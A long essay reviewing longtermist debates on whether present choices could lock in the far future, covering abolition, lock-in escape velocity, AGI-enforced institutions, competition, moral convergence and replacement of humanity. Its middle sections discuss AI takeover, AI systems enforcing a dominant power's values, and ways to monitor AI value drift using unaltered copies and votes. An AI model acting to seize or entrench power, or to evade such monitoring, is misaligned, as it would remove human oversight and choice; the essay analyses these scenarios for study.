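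Political explanations are harder to dismiss. Enslaved people in Haiti won their freedom in a revolution that began in 1791, before Britain abolished the slave trade or slavery. As many as 60,000 joined an uprising in Jamaica in 1831, which convinced many in London that slavery was becoming too dangerous to maintain. The following year, an electoral reform weakened the planters' supporters in Parliament. As more people worked for wages and more of them could vote, slavery might have lost support in many countries even without the campaigners Brown describes.

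Part of this disagreement is about how broadly to define the outcome. The date of the British ban was clearly contingent, since a bill to end the trade failed in the House of Commons in 1796 by four votes. But that defeat delayed the ban by only eleven years. MacAskill makes a much broader claim, that without the campaign slavery might still be legal and widespread today. To assess it, we need to compare the chance that nearly every country would have outlawed slavery by 2000 given the British campaign of the 1780s with the chance without it. The chance given the campaign is evidently high, so the dispute is about the chance without it.

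Counting abolitions doesn't settle whether abolition depended on an early fork, because the abolitions were not independent. Denmark decided to end its slave trade in 1792, fifteen years before Britain did, but it acted partly because its ministers expected Britain to act soon. Brazil stopped importing slaves in 1850 after British warships entered its ports. Haiti's abolition comes closest to having a separate origin, but its revolution drew on events in France.

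The Netherlands is a better comparison for MacAskill. It was rich, commercial and largely Protestant, but it never had a mass movement against slavery, and it freed the people enslaved in its Caribbean colonies only in 1863. Wealth and trade were evidently not enough to produce such a movement. Forced labour is also compatible with modern industry, since Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union both used it on a vast scale. These cases make it hard to believe that economic growth was bound to end slavery by any particular date. They don't show that slavery would have survived everywhere, because the Dutch did abolish it. But Britain had already made slavery disreputable by then, and we can't test what the Dutch would have done without British influence.

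### Whether societies set like glass

MacAskill calls the general lesson of cases like this "early plasticity, later rigidity". He compares history to molten glass, which people can blow into many shapes until it cools. His main example is China's Hundred Schools of Thought, the period before 221 BC when Confucians, Legalists, Mohists and others competed for influence. By the Song dynasty, more than a thousand years later, the culture was much harder to change. He thinks the whole world is now in a similarly malleable period, and that new technology could end it.

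The opinion experiment shows this pattern on a small scale. Once a party had taken a side, only a run of dissenters could reverse it, and the longer the cascade had lasted, the longer that run had to be. Constitutions may also become harder to change as they age. The US Constitution gained eleven amendments in its first six years but has gained only one since 1971.

Eric Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, objects that MacAskill offers no measure of how plastic a society is. Without one, it is hard to tell whether the present is unusually plastic, and MacAskill himself elsewhere describes today's world as having a single global culture. A useful measure would compare the success of similar efforts to change a society at different dates. Without that comparison, hindsight can make a society seem plastic early and rigid later, because the disputes that shaped a tradition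 look open and later ones look minor.

Schliesser also offers a different explanation of the Chinese example. Historians call much of the same era the Warring States period, and he suggests that ideas flourished because no empire could suppress them. The dates fit his account. The state of Qin conquered its rivals in 221 BC and tried to destroy many of the schools' books, and emperors of the next dynasty made Confucian learning a route to office. Ideas became entrenched when one government took control, rather than gradually with age. They could also be displaced later. China abolished its Confucian civil service examinations in 1905, lost its last emperor in 1912 and had a communist government by 1949.

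MacAskill can accept part of this, since he says change remained possible after the culture had set, and most of his examples of lasting values involve conquest. But the two explanations lead to different advice. If societies become harder to change as they age, people who want to influence the future should try to establish good values before it is too late. If they become harder to change because one power defeats or absorbs the rest, preserving the institutions that prevent this is more important. Schliesser prefers the second course and complains that MacAskill's argument gives institutions almost no role and technology too large a role. He points out that writing helped some ideas last for thousands of years but also allowed far more ideas to compete.

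## Judging whether a choice made now could last for millions of years

No government or legal code from 5,000 years ago is still in force, and most disputes of that time left no trace that anyone can follow. This record is the basis for the wash-out objection to planning for the distant future. The objection is that the effects of almost everything people do now will wash out, or fade until they no longer alter the long-run outcome, long before a million years have passed.

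### How small the yearly risk must be

Suppose that an arrangement has the same small chance r of coming undone each year. It then lasts 1/r years on average, and its chance of lasting T years is approximately

e^(−rT).

To have an even chance of lasting a million years, a choice must face a constant yearly risk of being undone, r, of about 7 in 10 million (ln 2 / 1,000,000) or less. An institution with an expected lifespan of a thousand years would be among the most durable in history, but at a constant yearly risk its chance of lasting 10,000 years is only about 1 in 22,000, and its chance of lasting a million is effectively zero.

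However, nobody knows r. Suppose there is a 99% chance that r is 1 in 1,000 and a 1% chance that it is 1 in 10 million. If r were the average of those two rates, the arrangement would almost certainly be gone within 10,000 years. But if the low rate is the true one, the arrangement has a 90% chance of lasting a million years, which makes its overall chance of lasting that long about 0.9%. Over very long periods, nearly all the chance of survival comes from the possibility that r is very low, even if that is improbable.

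An action's effects can also end because the same change would have happened without it. Let a be the yearly chance that something undoes the change, and b the yearly chance that the change would come about anyway if nobody had acted. The gap between the two branches of the fork then shrinks over time as

e^(−(a + b)t).

If a new legal right would last a thousand years on average, but other campaigners would have won it within about a century, then a is 0.001 and b is 0.01. Half of the difference the original campaign made is gone after 63 years, although the right itself will probably last much longer. In 1796, a bill to end Britain's slave trade was defeated by four votes, and the defeat affected the law for eleven years.

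### When a lasting difference is worth paying for

The philosopher Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, uses this kind of fading to test longtermism, the view that what people ought to do depends mainly on effects in the far future. He compares spending $1 million on public health programmes in poor countries, which would provide about 10,000 extra years of healthy life, with spending it to reduce the risk that humanity dies out in the next thousand years.

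Tarsney makes assumptions that are deliberately unfavourable to the second option. If all of humanity worked on nothing else for a thousand years, he supposes, it could lower the risk by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so it lowers the risk by 2 in 100 trillion. If people stay on Earth, survival is worth about 6 billion years of healthy life per year. The expected benefit is therefore approximately

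(2 × 10⁻¹⁴) × (6 × 10⁹) / r = 0.00012 / r

years of healthy life. This exceeds 10,000 only if r is below about 1.2 in 100 million, which would mean that the difference lasts more than 80 million years on average.

The requirement is much easier to meet if people settle other stars, because the number of stars within reach grows roughly with the cube of time. Tarsney assumes that settlers travel at a tenth of the speed of light and that each star supports 300 million people. Under these assumptions, the second option is better if r is below about 1.35 in 10,000 per year, or one event every 7,400 years on average.

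Tarsney then allows for uncertainty about the assumptions. Even someone who thinks there is only a one-in-a-thousand chance that people will settle space, and a one-in-a-thousand chance that r would then be as low as 1 in a million, should expect the second option to do at least 47 times as much good. He finds this uncomfortable because the result depends on multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous benefits, and many people doubt that this is a reasonable way to choose. He tentatively suggests planning for thousands or millions of years ahead, but not billions.

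Human extinction seems to be the clearest case of a lasting difference. Tarsney suspects that reforms to values and institutions fade faster, since later generations can reverse them or achieve them independently. But MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that the effects of extinction could fade too. If humans died out and most other mammals did not, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe at around 50%. On those figures, the chance that it would stay empty is only about a quarter. Preventing extinction would then mainly determine which civilisation lives here, so anyone who thinks preventing it matters must also have a view about which civilisations are better.

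### Why most effects may be small or unpredictable

Tarsney's calculation shows how much a lasting difference would be worth, but not how often people can make one. David Thorstad argues in *The scope of longtermism* that they rarely can, based partly on economists' studies of persistence. Within three decades of the end of the Vietnam War, the most heavily bombed districts did not differ detectably from the least bombed in population, poverty or consumption. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. If events on that scale leave so little trace in the places they hit, large and lasting effects are probably rare.

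This evidence has limits. Conley and Kelly argued that the data in persistence studies are often too weak to tell a large legacy from none, which makes lasting effects hard to rule out as well as to prove. Population and income are also more likely to recover than a language or religion that has died out.

Thorstad's other main argument is that an action's possible good and bad effects in the far future tend to cancel out. A driver could crash into the future founder of a world government or into her chief opponent, and we have no reason to expect one more than the other. Even after 2,000 years, historians would struggle to say whether Rome's destruction of Carthage made the present better or worse.

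He draws on a simple model of how much weight a forecast deserves. Suppose that the actual long-run effects of actions have a standard deviation σ_U around zero, and that forecasts of those effects have errors with a standard deviation σ_ε. A forecast should then be multiplied by

D = 1 / (1 + σ_ε² / σ_U²).

If the errors are typically ten times as large as the effects, D is 1/101, so a forecast of 1,000 units of good justifies expecting only about 10. An action can therefore be very likely to matter in a million years without giving anyone a reason to choose it.

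Thorstad accepts that there are exceptions, such as the search for dangerous asteroids. For $70 million, astronomers mapped about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide. An asteroid that size hits the Earth about every 600,000 years, and he supposes that an undetected one would have a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. He puts the cost at $7 for each future life saved if 10 trillion people are still to come, but he seems to have left out the low chance of an impact. Including it raises the cost to about $42,000, which is more than the best health charities spend to save a life. On the higher estimates of future population that he cites, the survey would still be a bargain.

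The asteroid survey avoids most of his objections because astronomers can calculate orbits decades ahead and it is clear which outcome is worse. Most attempts to improve laws or values have neither advantage.

### What would be needed to build something that lasts

Thorstad reasons from past cases, which might be a poor guide if new technology removes what used to cause change. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove those causes. The table compares what an early choice could achieve in the five pictures of the long-run future they consider.

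| Picture | Effect of an early choice after a million years |
|---|---|
| Humanity almost certainly dies out within a million years | Little, unless the choice changes those odds |
| Competition drives all intelligent life towards maximal reproduction | Little, since every route leads there |
| Moral reflection leads everyone to the same goal | Little, for the same reason |
| Nothing ever becomes predictable for as long as a thousand years | Perhaps large, but nobody could foresee it |
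| Society can become stable in many different forms | Potentially large and predictable |

The paper defends the last picture by arguing that an institution run by AGI could preserve its founders' values, act on them faithfully and protect itself from disruption. It describes the fourth picture as unlikely but allows that someone could make a reasonable case for any of the first three.

Preserving the values is mostly a storage problem. Writing keeps only a little of what a person thought, so readers of the Bible can't ask its writers about a dilemma that arose after their deaths. An AGI system that had learned a constitution and its purpose in detail could answer such questions, and engineers could copy it exactly. Suppose there are copies at ten sites, each with an independent 1% chance of destruction each year, and the surviving sites replace any lost copies by the year's end. The chance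 of losing all ten in the same year is 1 in 10²⁰. But a worldwide catastrophe could destroy every site at once. If such a catastrophe had a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000, it would destroy the whole system after 100,000 years on average, however many copies there were.

Acting faithfully on the values is harder. It requires AI systems that have the goals their founders intended and keep them as they learn. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that the systems have those goals in the first place. Finnveden and his co-authors think that a dominant institution would face a simpler version of this problem. It could make do with AI at roughly human level, spend heavily on testing, and ban rival systems that were more capable but less reliable. To detect changes in its systems' values, it could restart an unaltered copy of the original system, describe a new situation to it, and compare its judgement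 with that of systems that had been running for years. It could also give several copies different summaries of the facts and take a majority vote, but copies of one system may all make the same mistake, which a vote would not detect. As an extreme measure, the institution could ban any line of thought that tended to change its systems' values.

The final requirement is protection from nature and from enemies. One estimate puts the chance that natural disasters destroy humanity or end civilisation for good at about 1 in 10,000 per century. That is 1 in a million per year, which is already too high for an even chance of lasting a million years. An AI-run civilisation could do better because it would not need crops, and with nuclear power or stored energy it could survive several years without sunlight. Protection from enemies depends on a much larger assumption, that the institution already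 has overwhelming military and economic power. It could then watch everyone closely enough to stop them from building a rival.

Finnveden and his co-authors are fairly confident about storage and protection but less certain about faithful execution, because they cannot rule out every source of drift. They are most confident that stability is possible for a society that stays on Earth for millions of years, since it could avoid many problems by giving up technological progress. They think stability for a trillion years is also more likely than not to be possible, leaving aliens aside.

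The paper argues only that such an institution is feasible, and explicitly does not predict that anyone will build one. Perhaps few people would want one they could not later change. The paper does give one reason to expect stability eventually. If a society has some fixed chance each year of entering a state it will never leave, it will end up in one sooner or later. At 1 in 10,000 per year, the chance of avoiding it for 100,000 years is about 1 in 22,000. But this argument gives no special importance to the present. If society is bound to settle at some point, a choice made now matters only if it affects when that happens or which state society settles into.

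### How much this century might settle

MacAskill makes the stronger claim that such events are reasonably likely within the lifetimes of people now alive. He says answering the wash-out objection requires identifying effects that meet three conditions. The effects must be path dependent, meaning they could easily not have happened, and extremely persistent, lasting for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifespan. They must also change the expected value of the future in a way people can predict.

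He argues that constant change in the past does not show that change will continue, just as a roulette ball's unpredictable movement does not show that it will never settle in a slot. He describes seven developments that could remove familiar causes of change.

| Development | Cause of change it could remove | What it would require |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions that AGI enforces | Officials who die or reinterpret the rules | AI that stays loyal to a constitution |
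| Very long lives | Successors with different views | Rulers who do not change their own minds |
| Designed minds | New generations that reject old values | Designers who can fix values and choose to |
| Self-modification | People who change their minds | Precise control over one's own beliefs |
| Mature technology | Disruptive inventions | Few important discoveries left to make |
| Concentrated power | Foreign rivals | One dominant country or alliance |
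| Easy defence | Conquest | Defence that stays cheaper than attack |

Historical evidence bears on some of these developments. MacAskill gives the example of Stalin ruling for ever through digital copies of himself. But Finnveden and his co-authors mention an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which found that dictators who did not age would stay in power only about four years longer on average. Most must therefore lose power for reasons other than ageing, so long life would matter much less without the other developments. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage until attackers found ways round them. MacAskill answers that this pattern would stop if there were no surprising technologies left to discover, and that settlers in distant star systems might be especially easy to defend.

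MacAskill estimates that this century will reduce the expected variance in the value of the future by about a third, mostly through causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Variance measures how spread out the possible values are. Suppose, for illustration, that the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal chances, so the variance is 2,500. If events this century move the chance of the good outcome to either 79% or 21%, the remaining variance is 10,000 × 0.79 × 0.21, or about 1,660, which is a third less. MacAskill therefore expects this century to settle a good deal about the future's value, but far from all of it.

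The figure is his personal judgement, and he does not derive it from the seven developments. It also measures how much will be decided, whether or not anyone can influence the result. If an unforeseeable accident moved the odds to 79% or 21%, the variance would fall by the same amount, but his third condition would not be met. Thorstad's doubts apply most directly to that condition.

The timing depends on when AGI arrives. In August 2025 MacAskill cited a forecasting site's estimates of a 77% chance that it arrives by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2100. In *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, a summary posted on the web forum LessWrong, he gave a chance of over one in three that an intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration in which AI improves AI, would begin within ten years.

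Those forecasts now look cautious. By July 2026, the median forecast for the first general AI system on the same site, Metaculus, was November 2030. In November 2026, the research group METR estimated that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was making AI progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI. In response, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development.

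Some forecasts put AGI later. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that in June a panel of experts and practised forecasters gave a median date of 2050. The panel used a demanding definition, under which AI had to outperform the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that forecasters with the best records in geopolitics had underestimated the previous 18 months of AI progress more than AI experts had, which is a reason to give more weight to the earlier dates. An earlier date would bring the possible fork closer without making its effects more likely to last.

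### Whether a short hold on power could become permanent

A group might gain permanent control even if it lacks the technology for it at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can keep power for ten years. They use that time to secure another 20 years, then another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how fast the risk of losing power falls.

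Suppose that the leaders have a 10% chance of losing power during the first ten years, and that each stage lasts twice as long as the one before. If the risk halves at every stage, their chance of lasting for ever is

0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × …

which approaches 81%. If the risk stays at 10% per stage, the chance of lasting for ever is zero, because 0.9 multiplied by itself often enough becomes as small as anyone likes.

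| Risk of losing power | Chance of lasting 310 years | Chance of lasting 1.3 million years | Chance of lasting for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts at 10% and halves at each stage | 82% | 81% | 81% |
| 10% at each stage | 59% | 17% | 0 |
| Same every year as in the first decade | 4% | Effectively 0 | 0 |

In the middle row, a regime whose risk stays at 10% per stage still has about a one-in-six chance of lasting more than a million years, because reaching that age takes only 17 stages. Keeping the risk per stage constant is demanding, though, because the last stage lasts some 650,000 years, and the regime would have to face only the same risk over that whole period that it once faced over ten years.

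A regime's survival so far is weak evidence that its risk of collapse is falling in this way. If some regimes are fragile and others are sturdy from the start, the fragile ones tend to collapse first, so the old regimes that remain have a low rate of collapse even if none of them became more secure. To show that a regime was approaching escape velocity, one would have to identify what it had done to remove particular threats. MacAskill suggests that the founders of the United States might turn out to have succeeded, if their constitution shapes the institutions that AGI later enforces. The constitution has lasted for more than two centuries, but the technology that has maintained it so far is much less durable than AGI.

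Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* applies the same idea to a more hopeful case. A country that leads in AI might pause development for one month to think, then decide that it needs another month, and eventually pause for as long as it needs. If each renewal has a 90% chance of success, the chance of getting through twelve is only 28%. To sustain a long pause, the country would have to use the first months to make later renewals easier, for example by persuading rival countries to join. Unlike a dictatorship, though, a pause can achieve its purpose without lasting for ever.

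### Whether competition would break the lock

Robin Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) replies to an earlier version of MacAskill's argument. Hanson thinks MacAskill treats two different processes as one. In one, an immortal power with stable values takes over the world and prevents any change. In the other, many groups compete until the values best suited to competition become the most common. Only the takeover would let people in this century choose which values last.

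Hanson argues that immortality is not enough to produce a takeover, since it is easy to imagine a world of competing immortals. He also argues that it doesn't keep values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive their members, yet their values often change a great deal. Software doesn't age, but it stops working well as the systems around it change. He concludes that MacAskill's prediction depends on one AI system or organisation suddenly becoming far more powerful than everyone else, which he considers unlikely. He adds that even a power that ruled the Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years.

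Holden Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”*, answers a similar criticism from Hanson's blog. He accepts that technology is less likely to end competition between societies than to end ageing or natural disasters, but he suggests three ways competition might stop. A country that was a few months ahead in AI might gain a technological lead over its rivals equivalent to several centuries of progress. The major powers might foresee that danger and agree to divide up the galaxy. Or settlements in space might be easier to defend than to attack.

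Only the first of these resembles Hanson's sudden leap. Finnveden and his co-authors strengthen the case for the agreement. Rival powers often can't make a binding deal because each fears the other will break it later. If they could jointly build AI systems whose goal was to enforce the compromise, and give those systems enough military force, neither side would have to trust the other. But each would need to be able to check what the systems were really designed to do. A dominant coalition could therefore arise without a sudden takeover, although that doesn't make one likely. Karnofsky says this is one of the less developed parts of his argument.

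The billion-year limit is a weaker objection, because an arrangement that lasted until aliens arrived would still have lasted a thousand times as long as a million years.

Readers of MacAskill's LessWrong summary raised two further difficulties. One pointed out that settlers in different star systems could not communicate quickly enough to stay alike. Finnveden and his co-authors reply that colonies could stay alike without communicating if each carried the same error-corrected values and the same rules for settling disagreements. Another reader argued that the power to redesign minds would work like faster evolution, so groups that fixed their values would lose to those that stayed adaptable. Finnveden and his co-authors argue that AI systems with very different goals could be equally good at fighting and growing, so fixed goals need not be a handicap. If that is wrong, competition would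 favour some values over others, and the choices people make this century would matter less.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the summary gave a simpler argument that doesn't need a dominant power. Changes in technology, the economy and population cause much of the change in values and institutions. Those changes will slow down once an intelligence explosion and the settlement of space are over, so values and institutions will change more slowly too. This seems plausible, but they could change more slowly and still change at a rate far above 7 in 10 million per year. Values can also shift when technology doesn't change. In Macy's experiment, party positions diverged just because people could see how others had answered.

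MacAskill has proposed a long period of reflection before humanity makes any irreversible decision, with some limits on competition between countries in the meantime. Hanson's most practical point is that any authority strong enough to enforce this would also be strong enough to lock in its own values. Going by the figures in the escape-velocity example, a temporary mandate of ten years might take an authority most of the way to a permanent one.

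### Feedback between language models and their users

Values might also settle without anyone seizing power. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that language models and their users could lead each other into shared false beliefs. Developers train models on what people write, the models' answers influence what people believe and write next, and developers train new models on that writing.

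In their mathematical version, many users and one AI system try to estimate the same quantity. Each user takes noisy measurements and tells the AI system their current belief. The system combines all the beliefs and reports the result. Users treat the report as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they said themselves, so the same evidence counts again in every round. The outcome depends on the number of users, n, the weight λ₁ that the system gives to each user, and the weight λ₂ that each user gives to the system. The group goes permanently wrong if

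n × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

With 100 users, both weights need only exceed 0.1 to cross the threshold. Above it, repetition amplifies the earliest measurements faster than new ones can correct them, and the users become increasingly certain of a wrong answer. Below it, all users eventually reach the truth. Adding users makes the threshold easier to cross only if the weights stay the same, and Qiu and colleagues note that people may give each opinion less weight in a larger group. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI system learns from sources other than its users.

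The researchers then used a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, to simulate 100 people with opinions taken from online debates on four topics. In each round, the simulated people consulted an "authority" that had seen all their opinions and was played by the same model. The opinions started out spread across a scale from 0 to 1, but after 200 rounds they had clustered near 0.1 or 0.9. This is weak evidence about real people, because the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence about the topics.

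The most relevant data come from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over about a year. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in the users' messages. If feedback was narrowing people's ideas, variety should start to fall faster, or rise more slowly, whenever a newly trained version of the model replaced an old one. On their main measure, this happened at all three replacements they could study.

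Other results were less consistent. Over the whole period, variety fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after new versions arrived, but the loss was statistically significant on only two, which did not include the main measure. Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why the drops occurred. People may have started using the new versions for different tasks, for example, without changing their beliefs.

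A randomised experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could give some people a model trained on recent users' messages and others a model trained without them, then track both groups' opinions for several years. They would also need to check whether the variety of opinions recovered after people stopped using the models, because a loss that reverses within a few years is wash-out rather than lock-in.

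## Judging whether different starts would lead to similar futures

Even a civilisation that can make its choices last may reach much the same outcome whatever it chooses first. Competition might favour the same traits from any starting point, or reflection might lead people with different values to the same conclusions. People who still disagreed might trade until each had most of what they wanted.

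### Competition

The spread of farming is an example of competition forcing a change on people. According to Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, farmers got more food from a given area than hunter-gatherers did, so their populations grew larger and they usually won fights over land. Over thousands of years, most hunter-gatherers had to move, take up farming or die. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, so most people would probably not have chosen the change. Assadi uses "evolutionary future" to mean one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen.

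Three things could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong agreements between rivals, or a strong advantage for defenders. Some hunter-gatherers in the Andaman Islands in effect had a defensive advantage, and kept their way of life, because farmers could not easily reach them for a long time. To estimate the probability of an evolutionary future, Assadi multiplies the probabilities that each safeguard will be missing, given that the earlier ones are missing. Someone who puts each of these at 60% should give an evolutionary future a probability of at least 22% (0.6³), provided humanity survives. This assumes that competition would certainly produce such a future if all three safeguards were missing.

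But a future that nobody chose could still depend on early forks. Competition leads to the same result from every start only if one set of traits beats all the others, and the assumption that one does is the argument's weakest premise. Sets of traits may instead beat each other in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors. An early lead may also bring further advantages, as in Arthur's model of competing technologies.

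Competition might also leave values unchanged if groups with very different goals can be equally good at fighting and growing, as Finnveden and his co-authors argued of AI systems. Each group could then pursue its own aims once it was safe. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* argues instead that some values make a civilisation better at expanding into space, so the civilisations that expand most will tend to hold them. Even a small effect could be decisive. If one group's values let it grow 1% a year faster than a rival that started at the same size, it would be about 21,000 times as large as the rival after a thousand years. Neither could sustain exponential growth for long, though, because the speed of light limits how fast any group can reach new resources.

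Many practices that look like handicaps survive today. For example, countries often restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. Assadi suggests that technology now changes too quickly for competition to remove such practices, but that competition might remove them if progress slowed. Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, notes that cooperation also arises repeatedly, as in many-celled bodies and human societies, and leaves open whether competition or cooperation will shape the future.

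### Reflection

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, examines the arguments from reflection and trade. It considers whether most people with power would come to agree about what makes a future good, whether they would be right, and whether they would care enough to act on it. If reflection reliably led to all three, it would hardly matter who was in charge, because even a world dictator would discover what was good and pursue it. A surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay believed this.

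MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that a "mostly-great" future, one at least half as good as the best humanity could feasibly achieve, is a narrow target. If so, small disagreements could lose most of the value. Someone who thinks that future wellbeing is easier to achieve, or that many different societies would be about equally good, has less reason to worry about incomplete agreement.

People already agree on a great deal, but often about things useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want will both support curing diseases. With much more advanced technology, the first might aim for a life of constant bliss with hardly any desires. The second might consider such a life nearly worthless. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare people today to walkers who have each gone ten metres from the same spot. They are still close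 together, but slight differences in direction could leave them far apart after 100 miles.

Some agreement also comes from outside pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Past moral progress is weak evidence too, partly because people judge it by the values that happened to win. Many groups that gained rights had also campaigned for them, and the tens of billions of land animals people slaughter each year cannot do that.

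Greater wealth might make people more generous, since most want to spend only a limited amount on themselves. But MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, only 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return. AI advisers could correct factual and logical mistakes, but people might choose advisers that share their outlook, as politicians do.

Even two people who both wanted to create as much pleasure as possible would have to agree on which experiences are best and what kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. If there were ten such questions, and they had an independent 80% chance of agreeing on each, they would agree on all ten only about 11% of the time.

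A moral realist, who believes that there are moral facts independent of anyone's opinion, can reject that calculation. If a single correct theory answers all ten questions, people who find it will agree on all ten. Assadi compares this to physics, where we can expect future people to have very accurate beliefs because they are all studying the same world. People may disagree now just because humans are bad at philosophy. MacAskill and Moorhouse quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who thinks even the most celebrated philosophers can barely do it.

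MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that moral realism makes agreement more likely, but they doubt that people would act on the moral truth, which might strike most of them as alien. If believing it automatically motivated people, they might prefer not to learn it. If it didn't, they might learn it and carry on as before. Realists who think people can recognise goodness directly in their own experiences can reply that a good experience would both convince and attract them. But people might have to stop being human to have the best experiences.

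Many people take a middle position, that humans would eventually agree with each other but not with aliens. MacAskill and Moorhouse find this less plausible than it first seems, because the preferences humans share are too vague to lead them to such a specific point of agreement. They think it more likely that something about the world leads even very different thinkers to agree, or that even humans will end up disagreeing widely.

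They recommend acting mostly as if the first of these is true, partly because people can do more good if it is. That is a reason to act that way, but it isn't evidence that agreement will happen. Better evidence would come from groups that started with very different values, received the same information and deliberated separately. If their conclusions became more alike, that would support the realist, though the groups might still share human biases that aliens would lack.

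### Trade, threats and concentrated power

Trade could produce a good future even if only a small minority, perhaps as few as one person in a million, reached the right values and acted on them. Suppose most people want a pleasant civilisation in the Milky Way, while a minority wants as much happiness as possible, anywhere. The majority could keep the Milky Way and let the minority have every other reachable galaxy, so both would get nearly everything they want. Groups can sometimes also share the same resources. For example, if one group values bliss and another values wisdom, they could create people who have both.

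The argument is weakest when two groups each want as many resources as possible for incompatible purposes. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of two people who both value worship but follow different gods. Their values seem similar, but neither has much to offer the other. A group that began with 1% of the resources might then achieve only about 1% of what it wanted, even if it could trade.

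So trade can make the outcome less sensitive to who is ahead at the start, but the start still matters because what each group gets depends on what it owns and what would happen if negotiations failed. It also matters when they trade, because people who are fairly poor might give up their claim to distant galaxies in exchange for a comfortable life, but people who already had every comfort might want the galaxies too.

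Threats could destroy much of what trade achieves. In one of the essay's examples, Alice doesn't care about animals and threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob, who does care, gives her what she wants. Whether or not he pays, Bob is likely to think the world worse than if Alice had never been there. Suppose, for illustration, that people spend 1% of all resources on carrying out threats, and that each unit spent this way does 100 times as much harm as a well-used unit does good. The total value is then

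0.99 − (0.01 × 100) = −0.01,

so that 1% cancels out all the good done with the other 99%. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they have not studied threats in depth. They note that little public research exists, partly because people fear that spreading the ideas could make threats more common.

Concentrated power is a problem because a small ruling group may not include anyone with the right values. If one person in 1,000 holds them, ten randomly chosen rulers have about a 1% chance of including such a person, while 10,000 rulers would almost certainly include several. Real rulers are not a random sample, and in *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) expects people who become dictators to be more narcissistic and sadistic than average. Majority rule has a different weakness, since a majority could ban something it cares little about, even if a minority values it highly.

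MacAskill once estimated that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it could be. After considering these arguments, he raised his personal estimate to between 5% and 10%. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse adds that a future worth only a tiny fraction of the best one could still be far better than the present. He also thinks that views that reflection or trade leads to a great future are "not totally doomed".

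### Who might replace humanity

The same question arises if humanity dies out, because another species might rebuild civilisation or aliens might eventually settle this part of the universe. MacAskill's guesses about the two put the chance that it stays empty, E, at about a quarter. If a human future is worth H and a replacement is worth R on average, preventing extinction adds

H − (1 − E) × R.

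Forethought describes the value of preventing extinction as perhaps 75% lower than it would be without replacements. This figure assumes that a replacement would be as good as humanity. If a replacement would be only half as good, the reduction is 37.5%. If it would be a third better, preventing extinction would add nothing.

How likely a replacement is depends partly on why a technological species has evolved only once. Complex cells and animals would not have to evolve again if mammals survived, so it makes no difference here whether those steps were hard. The step that matters is the one from a clever mammal to a civilisation. The writer Alan Weisman, for instance, thinks baboons might have a reasonable chance of taking it, according to Scientific American's *Who Might Replace Us?*

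If this was a hard step with an average wait of 50 billion years, the chance that it would happen again in the next billion years is only 2%. But if it was easy and humans have been blocking other species from taking it, another species could take it if humans disappeared. A replacement would also be likely if only a lack of oxygen had delayed the step, because there is now enough. The table shows how much these readings matter. Its figures are invented, except in the first row.

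| Reading of the step | Another species rebuilds | Aliens come if none does | Region stays empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill's guesses | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Hard, but aliens still likely | 2% | 50% | 49% |
| Hard, and aliens rare | 2% | 5% | 93% |
| Easy once humans are gone | 95% | 50% | 2.5% |

If replacements would be as good as humanity, the last column also shows how much of the value of preventing extinction remains after allowing for them. That share ranges from almost nothing to almost everything, and we cannot determine which row is right from the only technological species we know of.

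MacAskill's two guesses may also be linked. He gives aliens the same 50% chance whether all life on Earth dies or intelligence merely fails to evolve again. But if mammals survived for hundreds of millions of years without producing another civilisation, that would suggest that civilisations are hard to produce anywhere. Suppose there is a 50% chance that civilisations arise easily, in which case each kind of replacement has a 90% chance. Otherwise they arise with difficulty, and each has a 10% chance. Another species would still rebuild civilisation half the time, but if none did, the chance of aliens would fall to 18%. Overall, the region would stay empty 41% of the time.

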